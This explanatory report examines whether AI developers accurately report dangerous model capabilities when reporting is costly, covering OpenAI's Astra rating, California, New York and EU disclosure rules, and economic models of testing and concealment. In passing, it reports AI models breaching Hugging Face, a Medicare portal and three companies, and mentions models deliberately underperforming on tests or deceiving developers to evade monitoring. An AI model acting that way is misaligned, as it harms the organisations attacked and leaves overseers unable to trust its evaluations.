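# Do AI Developers Report Dangerous Capabilities Accurately When the Report Costs Them?

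## What developers must report, and what a report costs them

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's own rules require it to halt further development when a model reaches that level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. The announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), rested largely on tests that OpenAI ran itself.

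Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable mass harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks without human help. They then publish the results, file them with a government, or both. Much of what outsiders know about a new model's dangerous capabilities comes from these self-reports, which are developers' statements about their own tests. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, opens with findings that publishing safety rules was already an industry practice among the major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

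Under some rules, legal or self-imposed, a developer that finds a dangerous capability in its model faces a delay, tighter security, restricted sales or a halt. The same developer chooses the tests, interprets the scores and writes the report. Its incentive to understate the danger depends on what the rules require it to report and on the consequences of reporting honestly.

### From a test score to an obligation

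Most large developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the levels of ability (capability thresholds) at which stronger safeguards or a halt become necessary, and the developer's planned response at each. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and write working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

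At the High capability level, OpenAI must have strong safeguards before release and suitable security during development. At the Critical level, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it has considerable control over how long a halt lasts.

A rating depends on more than one score. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI rated its model Astra. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. The answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. On this test, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also built a chain of attacks that broke out of a hardened browser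 and ran commands on the host computer. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

People at OpenAI or on its board make that judgement. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Their evidence depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A strong model tested half-heartedly can get the same score as a weak model tested thoroughly. OpenAI's framework addresses one version of this problem. If a model deliberately underperforms, the company should find a test method that overcomes the behaviour or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

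OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite its Critical rating. *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported the rating and described strengthened protections.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union

Three sets of rules now turn parts of this voluntary practice into duties. SB 53 is in force, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet the safety duties of the European Union's AI Act. The code is voluntary, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explained in *EU AI Act* (2025), but developers sign it to show that they comply with the act, which is binding.

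Both state laws cover "frontier" developers, whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The table lists a large developer's duties.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | On the developer's website; yearly review; material changes published with reasons within 30 days | Same | To the EU's AI Office within five business days of internal approval |
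| Test results | Public summary at or before release | Same | Detailed report to the AI Office by the time of release |
| Risk from internal use | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, or on another schedule that office accepts | No separate filing |
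| Incidents | Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Same office within 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | AI Office within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

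Both state laws concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The public report at release must summarise the developer's assessments of that risk, their results, and how far third parties took part. Developers can meet this requirement with the system card they already publish with a new model.

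SB 53 prohibits any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or its management. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer that honestly and reasonably underestimates a model's abilities does not violate the ban. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty clause applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the clause sets no fine for those that don't.

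*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a California law that relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, supports this approach, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

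New York's law largely copies California's. The Governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed the amendment that gave it its present form on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The period for reporting an incident starts earlier under New York's law, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Large developers must also file a statement of ownership and contacts every two years, and they face a penalty of $1,000 a day if they don't file it or don't correct false information. The New York office may also consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, which is perhaps more important in the long run. California's SB 53 contains no comparable general power.

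The EU code requires far more detail. According to Samwald and colleagues, the report to the AI Office must contain every test result relevant to the risk, how testers scored and elicited the model, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer must justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It may redact only what national security law requires. The full report can come up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and receives an interim version without delay. The public gets at most a summary, and only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

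The code carries no fines of its own, but *Article 101* of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers who intentionally or negligently breach the Act, including by giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with more than €500 million in turnover, and a company with €10 billion could be fined €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company it applies to.

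### Where the cost comes from

Developers face penalties for staying silent or making false statements, which encourages disclosure. But a high result brings further burdens for a developer that reports it truthfully, and these discourage disclosure. Publication also has commercial and reputational effects that neither a statute nor a framework fixes in advance.

Astra gives some idea of how much a result can burden a developer. Once OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical ability, it paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet tighter security requirements. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. It had also begun to monitor all use of Astra with software tools, and it estimated that its monitoring system added an overhead of roughly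 20% of the computing power being monitored. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards as a whole had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research."

Some of that burden had a different cause. In July, another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI attributes a two-week pause in some of its training to that breach. It kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August while it raised security standards in response to both the breach and the Astra finding. Nobody outside the company can precisely separate the effects of the rating from those of the breach. The burdens have continued. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI described holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and acknowledged that its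 safety requirements slow its releases.

It is harder to tell whether a report helps or hurts a developer commercially. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate defensive work by agencies and businesses. OpenAI also warned customers that safety checks might slow or stop harmless tasks. But a Critical rating advertises technical strength as well as danger, and some customers and investors may see a frightening result as a reason to buy or invest. OpenAI's release notice introduced Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, and gave the rating in the next sentence.

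SB 53 mostly penalizes reporting failures. It does not set capability thresholds, and it does not require a halt or restrict sales because of a test result. A large developer must describe its own thresholds and how it will apply safeguards when a model reaches them. That description is binding because a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces the same penalty as one that files a false report. To the extent that the Preparedness Framework serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical is a legal duty in California. The RAISE Act also has this compliance provision.

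So the burden depends on what the developer chose to promise. A company that commits to stop at a given level takes on more legal exposure than one that commits to hold a review. A company can also amend its promise without anyone's approval, so long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI revised its own in April 2025 and was rewriting it again in August 2026, according to Axios. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI scored models after counting the effect of safeguards, and could release only those at "medium" risk or below and further develop only those at "high" or below. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision made it possible to release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

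The EU code goes further with a general rule that signatories may proceed with development, release or use only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. Signatories define the risk levels themselves, but each set must be measurable and include at least one level that the model has not reached. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainties such as weak elicitation. A developer under the code therefore has less room to write a framework in which no result has consequences.

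### Findings and incidents

A capability finding, such as Astra's Critical rating, concerns what a model can do, while an incident, such as the breach of Hugging Face, is an event. A developer can keep a finding to itself more easily than an incident, because a test result can stay on the developer's own computers, while a breach usually leaves a victim who may notice.

US state law requires prompt reports of incidents only, and defines them narrowly. Under SB 53 a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

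- access to, tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

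Theft of a model's weights does not by itself qualify if it injures nobody, and neither does a test score, however high. New York uses the same definition. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, concluded at the end of November that no case of an AI system breaking out of its controls had yet clearly met that definition.

That leaves the timing of many disclosures to the companies. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The rules are less clear in Europe. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the AI Act's definition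 of a serious incident arguably does not cover a hack that causes no injury, serious damage or violation of rights. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

No broad federal rule requires developers to disclose alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm, as the broadcaster CNA explained in September 2026. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, but neither rule creates a general duty to publish test results.

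State law fills part of the gap by requiring a large developer to publish a summary of its results when it releases a model. Before then, the only regular report is the quarterly summary of risks from internal use, which both states exempt from public-records requests. SB 53's reporting clauses did not oblige OpenAI to announce its suspicions about Astra on 7 August. OpenAI had to publish a summary only when it released the model on 3 September, and if it had kept Astra for its own staff, the public would have had no statutory right to the result. The quarterly duty covers "any assessment" of internal-use risk that the developer makes. A developer that makes none has nothing to send, although it may then be in breach of its own framework, which must describe how it assesses that risk.

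### How a report can mislead

Concealment, meaning any deliberate act or omission that leaves the recipient believing a model is less capable than the developer knows or suspects, seldom requires a lie. The state laws deal most directly with false statements and missing documents. They reach poor testing mainly where the developer's own framework promised something better. A report can mislead in at least seven ways, some of which also happen by honest mistake:

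- The developer states a result or a rating that it knows to be false.
- It tests with weak elicitation, such as few attempts or no tools, and accurately reports the low score.
- It does not run the test, so that there is no costly result to report, a choice known as strategic ignorance.
- It reads the threshold so narrowly that a strong result falls short, which some safety experts suspected of OpenAI even before the Astra announcement, according to Fortune (2026).
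- It rewrites the threshold as its models approach it.
- It delays the report until after the decisions that the report should have informed.
- It writes in terms too vague to check, or redacts the telling details, as SB 53 allows for trade secrets and security so long as the developer describes and justifies the redaction where it can.

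## The view that costs drive findings into hiding

People who want to keep reporting separate from consequences start from the idea that a developer would have little reason to do any of these things deliberately if an honest report had no bad consequences for it. When a rule attaches a burden to a result, whoever holds the result can respond by looking less hard, keeping fewer records or telling fewer people. Regulators may then learn less than if they had asked for the information and promised not to use it against the company.

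Such choices are hard to prove. A team that drops an expensive round of tests can call it a budget decision, and a manager who asks for a phone call instead of a memo leaves little for an investigator to find.

### The cost of finding out

A hypothetical developer has trained a new model but not yet tested it for dangerous capabilities. It estimates a 30% chance that thorough testing would reveal a capability above its threshold. That finding would delay the model's release, costing $200 million, while a finding below the threshold would change nothing. Testing therefore has an expected cost of 0.3 × $200 million, or $60 million, on top of the price of the tests. If the developer doesn't test, it avoids that cost and releases on schedule.

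It may still have good reasons to test. It may value the knowledge, because thieves could steal a dangerous model that it failed to secure, or because courts could hold it liable for harm. A regulator may also penalise ignorance. Let V be the value that the developer places on knowing, N the penalty it expects for not having tested, and t the price of the tests, all in millions of dollars. Testing pays when

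V + N > 60 + t

If V and N are both zero, the developer won't test even if the tests are free.

This result depends on four assumptions. The first is that the burden comes from finding the dangerous ability rather than from the ability itself, so an untested model would be released on time. The second is that the developer reports whatever it finds, since testing would cost it less if it could hide a bad result. The third is that outsiders are unlikely to discover the ability. The fourth is that the developer is free to skip the test, which is the least realistic assumption for a large developer that must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. But a developer that has to test can still run a weak test. If that test would catch the dangerous ability only one time in three, the expected cost falls from $60 million to $20 million, and the developer will probably have a reassuring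 score to publish.

The more a developer suspects a bad result, the more the burden discourages it from testing. A developer that puts the chance of a bad result at 1% expects to lose only $2 million by testing, while one that puts it at 80% expects to lose $160 million.

A framework can make testing less expensive than ignorance by treating doubt about a dangerous ability like a finding that the ability exists, as OpenAI did with Astra. If the hypothetical developer faced the same $200 million delay whenever it could not rule out a dangerous ability, ignorance would cost it $200 million for certain, while a conclusive test would cost it $60 million on average. This only works if the developer is honest about its doubts, because the developer also decides what it can rule out.

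### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Economists analyzed strategic ignorance for ordinary products, starting from an argument that markets can make disclosure rules unnecessary. If buyers know that sellers have tested their products, the sellers with the best results will publish them. Buyers will then think worse of sellers who don't publish, so those with middling results will publish too, and eventually only those with the worst results will have nothing to gain from publishing.

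Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found a paradox in this argument. In their model, where testing is free, a seller will forgo testing and disclosure only if disclosing test results is mandatory. Without a disclosure rule, buyers have reason to assume that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result. Under a rule, a seller with a result would have to publish it, so buyers can believe that a silent seller doesn't know its product's quality. The seller can then skip testing without arousing suspicion.

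In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) studied firms that have to pay to learn how much harm their products will cause. Buyers can't tell whether a silent firm has bad results or none, so they don't assume the worst, and firms with bad results keep quiet. If the law requires disclosure, firms that test must publish bad results too, so testing is worth less to them and fewer pay for it.

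Testing does not stop altogether in this model. Under a disclosure duty, the value of a test to a firm is

E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

Here h is the harm buyers expect from the product, and π(h) is the firm's profit when buyers know h. The first term is the firm's average profit if it learns the harm, tells buyers and sets its price accordingly. The second is its profit if everyone assumes an average harm. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the difference is positive, so firms still test when testing is cheap enough.

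A capability threshold can turn that gain into a loss, because it adds a large cost to a bad result. Suppose a clean result would bring the invented developer $50 million in extra sales. Under a duty to disclose, testing would change its profit by 0.7 × $50 million − 0.3 × $200 million, an average loss of $25 million before the price of the tests. If it could hide a bad result and release the model as though it had never tested, it would gain $35 million on average. It would therefore test only if disclosure were voluntary.

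A disclosure duty therefore reduces testing when firms choose how much to test, when they could otherwise hide a bad result, and when the authorities can enforce disclosure better than they can enforce testing. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a government able to regulate testing perfectly should also require disclosure. In practice, regulators know too little to regulate testing that well. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. AI developers have much more freedom because they design many of their own tests.

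Voluntary disclosure may still not be the better rule for AI. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, it is better for society only if the extra good news that firms publish is worth more than the bad news they withhold. Someone buying a lawnmower benefits from learning that it is safer than expected. But the main purpose of reporting dangerous capabilities is to get bad news to people who can act on it. Probably the best argument for allowing silence is that a developer who tests and says nothing still knows what it has built and can guard it accordingly.

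An earlier paper by one of the same economists, Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), favours requiring sellers to disclose what they know. Shavell concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to gather information, so a rule that leads sellers to investigate less can be an improvement. Buyers, however, may need to be free to keep silent, because they might otherwise not gather information that is useful to society.

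The case for requiring sellers to disclose is weaker if they know more than buyers before they investigate. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2020) showed that mandatory disclosure then no longer produces the best possible outcome, and that voluntary disclosure can sometimes do better. AI developers usually know more than buyers before formal testing begins, because their staff have watched the model during training and may have used it in their own work.

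### Evidence that a company creates against itself

Testing can also hurt a company by producing evidence that regulators can use against it. During a costly environmental review of its Colorado brewery, Coors discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state's health department then used what Coors had disclosed to seek more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) recount the case in *Environmental Self-Auditing* and note that the department would never have known of the violations without the company's own investigation.

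Their model shows why firms in this position investigate too little. A firm can't fix a problem until it finds it, but searching produces documents and potential whistleblowers, which make a regulator more likely to find the problem too. Suppose a violation does $1 million of harm, and the regulator has a 30% chance of detecting it if the firm has investigated and a 15% chance if it hasn't (probabilities from an example by Pfaff and Sanchirico). If the fine is $3.33 million, a firm that investigated expects to pay $1 million. That equals the harm, so the firm will fix any problem that costs less than $1 million to fix. A firm that never investigated expects to pay only $500,000.

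Investigating thus doubles the expected fine for any problem the firm then leaves unfixed. The firm also gains too little from investigating when a problem is worth fixing, because preventing $1 million of harm saves it an expected fine of only $500,000.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic remedy is to impose larger fines on firms that have not investigated. If the fine for these firms were $6.67 million, they would expect to pay $1 million, the same as firms that had investigated, and looking would no longer put a firm at a disadvantage. Regulators seldom know how hard a firm has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest relying on visible signs, such as whether the firm disclosed the violation itself or whether the regulator found it using the firm's internal documents. They would also impose an extra fine for problems the firm would have fixed if it had known about them.

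An AI developer's test logs and internal messages could incriminate it the way Coors' review incriminated Coors. A developer with no worrying results on file may also find it easier to claim SB 53's good-faith exemption, which gives developers a reason to write down less.

### A reporting mandate that backfires

*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) adds competition to the problem in a model of money laundering. Each bank sees only part of a launderer's activity, so banks could catch more by pooling what they know. In the model, each bank trains detection software on its own records and sends the resulting settings to a coordinator. The coordinator combines them into a shared system, and a regulator uses the system's risk scores to decide which transactions to freeze.

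A bank can distort the data it sends so that its customers look safer than they are. Honest reporting leads to investigations that the bank must pay for, and reveals something about its business to competitors. Closer monitoring also drives away customers who dislike delays and frozen accounts. The bank bears these costs alone, but all the banks benefit from catching launderers.

Ni and colleagues propose rewarding banks for accurately estimating the probability that a transaction was illegal. Once the authorities confirm whether it was, each bank receives a basic credit of 1 − (p − y)², where p is its estimate and y is 1 if the transaction was illegal and 0 if it wasn't. A bank that believes the probability is 70% maximises its expected credit by reporting 70%.

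Truthful reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no bank gains by distorting its reports while the others report truthfully, if

V₀ / (1 − γ) × Pr(illicit) > c + κI

The left side is the reward for accuracy. V₀ is the initial value of detecting an illegal transaction, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when this value fades more slowly, and Pr(illicit) is the probability that a transaction is illegal. The right side is the cost of honesty, where c is the bank's cost of an investigation and κI is the cost of the information it gives away. Competition for customers adds another cost to the right side, so banks in a more competitive market need a larger reward. The result is exact only for a very large group of banks. In a smaller group, each bank still gains by distorting its reports slightly.

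The paper's title overstates its results. Ni and colleagues prove that voluntary sharing without rewards leaves society worse off than no sharing when competition is intense. For mandatory sharing, they prove only that it can do worse than their reward scheme. In their simulations of banks, mandatory sharing barely improved on no sharing, achieving 56% of the best possible welfare compared with 54%, while the reward scheme achieved 87%.

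Even distorted reports helped a little in a separate simulation with 1.4 million synthetic transactions. Banks working alone missed 21.9% of illegal transactions. Banks that deliberately made their software less sensitive before sharing it missed 19.8%, and truthful banks missed 10.4%. Ni and colleagues chose the size of the distortion themselves, so the simulation does not show how much real banks would distort their reports.

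The model supports the general point that a duty to report in AI may achieve little if honest reporting is expensive and accuracy earns nothing. The proposed remedy is harder to apply to AI developers. A bank's investigation costs in the model depend on the combined reports of all the banks, so one bank among many can hardly reduce its costs by distorting its report. An AI developer's costs depend mostly on its own report. The invented developer could avoid the entire $200 million by understating one result, so a reward for accuracy would have to be very large.

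The reward also depends on someone eventually establishing the truth independently of the bank's report. Audits and police investigations can do this for money laundering. If a developer understates a dangerous capability, the truth may not come out until someone uses that capability, and perhaps not even then.

### Confidential channels and safe harbours

Several proposals for AI try to reduce what developers lose by reporting honestly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), written partly by people who worked at Google DeepMind, warns that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. It suggests that developers report commercially sensitive details, such as how they trained a model, only to government. Evidence of dangerous capabilities would also go to other developers and independent experts,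 with the company's name removed where the evidence could damage its reputation. Government would normally still know which company had reported. Developers would have to contribute information to receive it from the others, which would give them a reason to take part.

If participation were voluntary, developers could also pay a deposit and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith. If it were compulsory, Kolt and colleagues would add a safe harbour, a promise that reporting will not expose developers to legal liability. They would still penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting.

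*The Courtesy Regime*, an essay published in August 2026, argues that the body that receives safety information should have no power to punish, on the model of aviation's confidential reporting scheme. Developers would still have to report serious accidents but would get confidentiality and immunity when they reported lesser failures. California already partly divides these roles between its Office of Emergency Services and its Attorney General, but SB 53 does not offer the immunity the essay recommends.

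Tiered disclosure, which gives different readers different amounts of detail, is a more modest way to reduce what developers lose by reporting. The EU code already works roughly like this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, calls for tiered disclosure to complement independent evaluation.

### Reports without consequences

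The main objection to this view is that a report protects people only if someone acts on it. If the invented developer could report a dangerous capability in confidence and still release the model on schedule, it would no longer have a $60 million incentive to skip testing. The government would know more, but the public would be no safer unless the government acted on the information. The developer also builds safeguards during the delay that costs it $200 million.

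A safe harbour that covers only legal liability avoids this problem, because the developer still has to build the safeguards. But it leaves much of the incentive to hide findings. If the whole $200 million cost comes from delay, immunity from lawsuits saves the developer nothing. It would help more with a developer whose main fear was that its test records would be used in court.

*The Courtesy Regime* warns that keeping mandatory reports confidential can produce "compliance without knowledge", in which developers file their reports but their customers, insurers and outside researchers learn nothing.

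Pfaff and Sanchirico report that by 2000, 21 U.S. states had created some form of legal privilege for companies' environmental audits. According to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), this kind of privilege kept confidential audit documents out of court and away from opponents. Some states also offered immunity for violations that companies found and corrected.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency was more cautious. Under its 1995 policy, it would waive the part of a fine that reflects the gravity of a violation if the company found the problem through systematic auditing, reported it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. The company still had to pay for the correction. The policy excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm. With a similar exclusion for AI, most findings above a capability threshold would not qualify for a waiver, since those thresholds are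 meant to identify models that might cause serious harm.

Immunity can also protect reckless firms. Pfaff and Sanchirico cite a 1996 argument by Dana that immunity for violations found in audits would weaken firms' incentive to prevent and fix them. With broad enough immunity, an AI developer could train a dangerous model behind poor security, promptly report what the model can do, and escape liability if someone stole it. Pfaff and Sanchirico answer that regulators can encourage investigation without weakening prevention by raising fines for firms that don't investigate. They are also wary of relying on lower fines for firms that disclose, because a firm could report minor violations to draw the regulator's attention away from serious ones.

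## The view that costs are workable if hiding costs more

Supporters of this view want regulators to keep the delays and security requirements that follow a dangerous finding, but make the penalty for hiding one worse than those consequences. Similarly, drivers who cause an accident usually tell the police, even though this may lead to a fine, because the penalty for a hit-and-run is much worse.

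### Trading a gamble for a certain cost

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, set out the theory of self-reporting for people who know they have done something harmful. An authority examines each person with probability p, and anyone it catches pays a sanction s. Someone who commits the harmful act therefore expects to pay p × s, and commits it only if the benefit is at least that large.

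If the authority offers a smaller sanction, r, to violators who report themselves, a violator compares the certain r with the expected sanction for staying silent, p × s, and reports if r is no larger. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives an example in which the fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, so a violator who stays silent expects to pay $100. If the fine for those who report is $99, violators will report, and deterrence hardly changes because they pay only $1 less than they would have expected to pay by staying silent.

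The authority saves money because it no longer has to inspect those who report themselves. Suppose it oversees 1,000 firms, 200 of which pollute, and inspects 10% of all firms. Without reports, it makes 100 inspections. If the 200 polluters report themselves, it can inspect 10% of the remaining 800 and make only 80 inspections, while any firm that stays silent still faces the same 10% chance of inspection.

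Reporting also removes risk for the violator, who swaps a 10% chance of losing $1,000 for a certain loss of about $100. People who dislike gambles would pay slightly more than $100 for that certainty, so the authority can charge them that much without discouraging reports. The authority also rarely has to carry out its harshest threats, because if the threat of prison persuades everyone to report, nobody goes to prison for hiding.

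Malik (1993) independently reached a similar result in *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution*, which deals with pollution that depends partly on chance. According to *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021), both papers found that self-reporting can achieve a given level of compliance at a lower cost.

Kaplow and Shavell conclude that when there are several kinds of harmful act, the authority should examine people who report no harm most often, and people who admit to the worst acts not at all, because someone who has already accepted the highest sanction has nothing left to hide. An AI regulator that followed this advice would spend most of its effort on developers that report that their models are harmless.

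Early reporting also leads to earlier repairs. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) presents a model in which firms that report a violation always clean up when it is worth doing, while silent firms clean up only if the authority catches them. For an AI developer, cleaning up would mean securing the AI model against theft and restricting its dangerous abilities. Timing probably matters more here than for many chemical spills, because security measures do little once thieves have copied the model.

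But this also limits how far AI regulators can copy the theory. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the enforcement authority can make reporting attractive by reducing the sanction, and if the chance of detection is 10%, it has to reduce the sanction by about 90%. An AI regulator can't waive 90% of a developer's safeguards in return for honesty, because the safeguards are the reason it wants the report. It can waive fines, but otherwise it has to penalize hiding more heavily or make it easier to detect.

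### How large the penalty must be

Let C be the cost that an honest report triggers, p the detection probability, meaning the chance that a concealed finding later comes to light, and F the extra penalty for having hidden it. A developer that reports pays C. A developer that hides the finding pays nothing if it succeeds. If it fails, it pays C + F, because it has to accept the original burden as well as the penalty. It therefore does better to report when

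C ≤ p(C + F)

which is the same as

F ≥ C(1 − p)/p

The hypothetical developer from the previous section would lose $200 million if it reported a capability above its threshold. The table gives the penalty that would make reporting the capability cheaper than hiding it. The last column assumes that a developer caught hiding a finding pays the penalty but never bears the $200 million cost, so the penalty F must be at least C/p.

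| Detection probability | Penalty needed if a caught developer still bears the $200 million | Penalty needed if it escapes the $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $22 million | $222 million |
| 50% | $200 million | $400 million |
| 25% | $600 million | $800 million |
| 10% | $1.8 billion | $2 billion |
| 1% | $19.8 billion | $20 billion |

The last column may be closer to reality when the cost is a delay. A developer that hid the finding and launched on time has already earned the revenue that an honest report would have postponed, and a regulator can't impose the delay retroactively. But withdrawing a model that customers rely on could cost more than delaying it would have, and the penalty could then be smaller.

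California's maximum fine of $1 million is far too small to deter hiding by itself. With that fine, the developer would report only if the detection probability exceeded about 99.5%. If it could escape the delay by launching first, even certain detection wouldn't make it report. A fine of $300 million, about the European Union's maximum for a company with €10 billion in turnover, would be enough at a detection probability of 40% if the developer still faced the delay.

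Regulators can't make up for weak detection by raising the penalty indefinitely. Kaplow and Shavell cap the sanction and interpret the cap as the violator's wealth. If the hypothetical developer were worth $1 billion, it could pay no more than that in total, and it would have reason to report only if the detection probability were at least 20%.

The developer also acts on its own estimate of the probability of detection. Polinsky and Shavell point out in their 1998 essay that deterrence depends on perceived sanctions and detection rates. If developers take a year to notice that a regulator has improved its inspections, their reports will take at least a year to improve.

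Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people often fail to report their own violations in practice. The discount for reporting may be too small, people may underestimate the penalty or not realise what they have done, and some people know that the authority is unlikely to catch them. Kaplow and Shavell think the first reason is common, because the law often offers modest discounts even where detection is far from certain. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* found that the violations companies disclosed to the US Environmental Protection Agency were typically minor. Small discounts may help to explain this, because companies lose little by admitting minor violations.

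Reducing the burden on honest reports has the same effect as raising the penalty for hiding. In the formula above, halving C halves the F the regulator needs. In *Truth or Consequences?*, Livernois and McKenna (1996) showed that when firms report their own pollution, lower fines for breaking the standard can, under plausible conditions, raise compliance rates.

### What a cover-up costs beyond the fine

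Statutory fines are only one part of F, the loss a firm suffers if its concealment is exposed. Evans, Gilpatric and Liu (2009) note in *Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring* that a firm hiding its pollution can be exposed by employees, journalists, campaign groups or chance. The firm may then face legal liability, and its market value may fall immediately in anticipation of that liability.

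Reputation could matter far more than fines. For a developer valued at $100 billion, a 2% fall in share price after a scandal would cost the owners $2 billion. But only the loss from the cover-up belongs in F. If customers leave because the model is dangerous, they would also have left after an honest report, so that loss belongs in C and makes honesty less attractive. Concern for reputation therefore encourages reporting only to the extent that the public resents the deception more than the danger.

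Victims of a dangerous model could sue its developer whether or not it had reported the danger, but proof that it knew and kept quiet could increase the damages, especially where courts award punitive damages. Such cases usually begin only after someone has been harmed, and the victims have to trace the harm to the model. A developer hiding an ability that nobody has yet misused may therefore consider a lawsuit a remote threat. If the harm is catastrophic, the damages may also far exceed what the developer can pay.

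Securities law protects investors from misleading statements more readily than from silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main provision against misleading statements, but can sue if the omission makes something the company said misleading. A developer that told investors its model had passed every safety test while concealing a failure would face more legal risk than one that never mentioned the tests.

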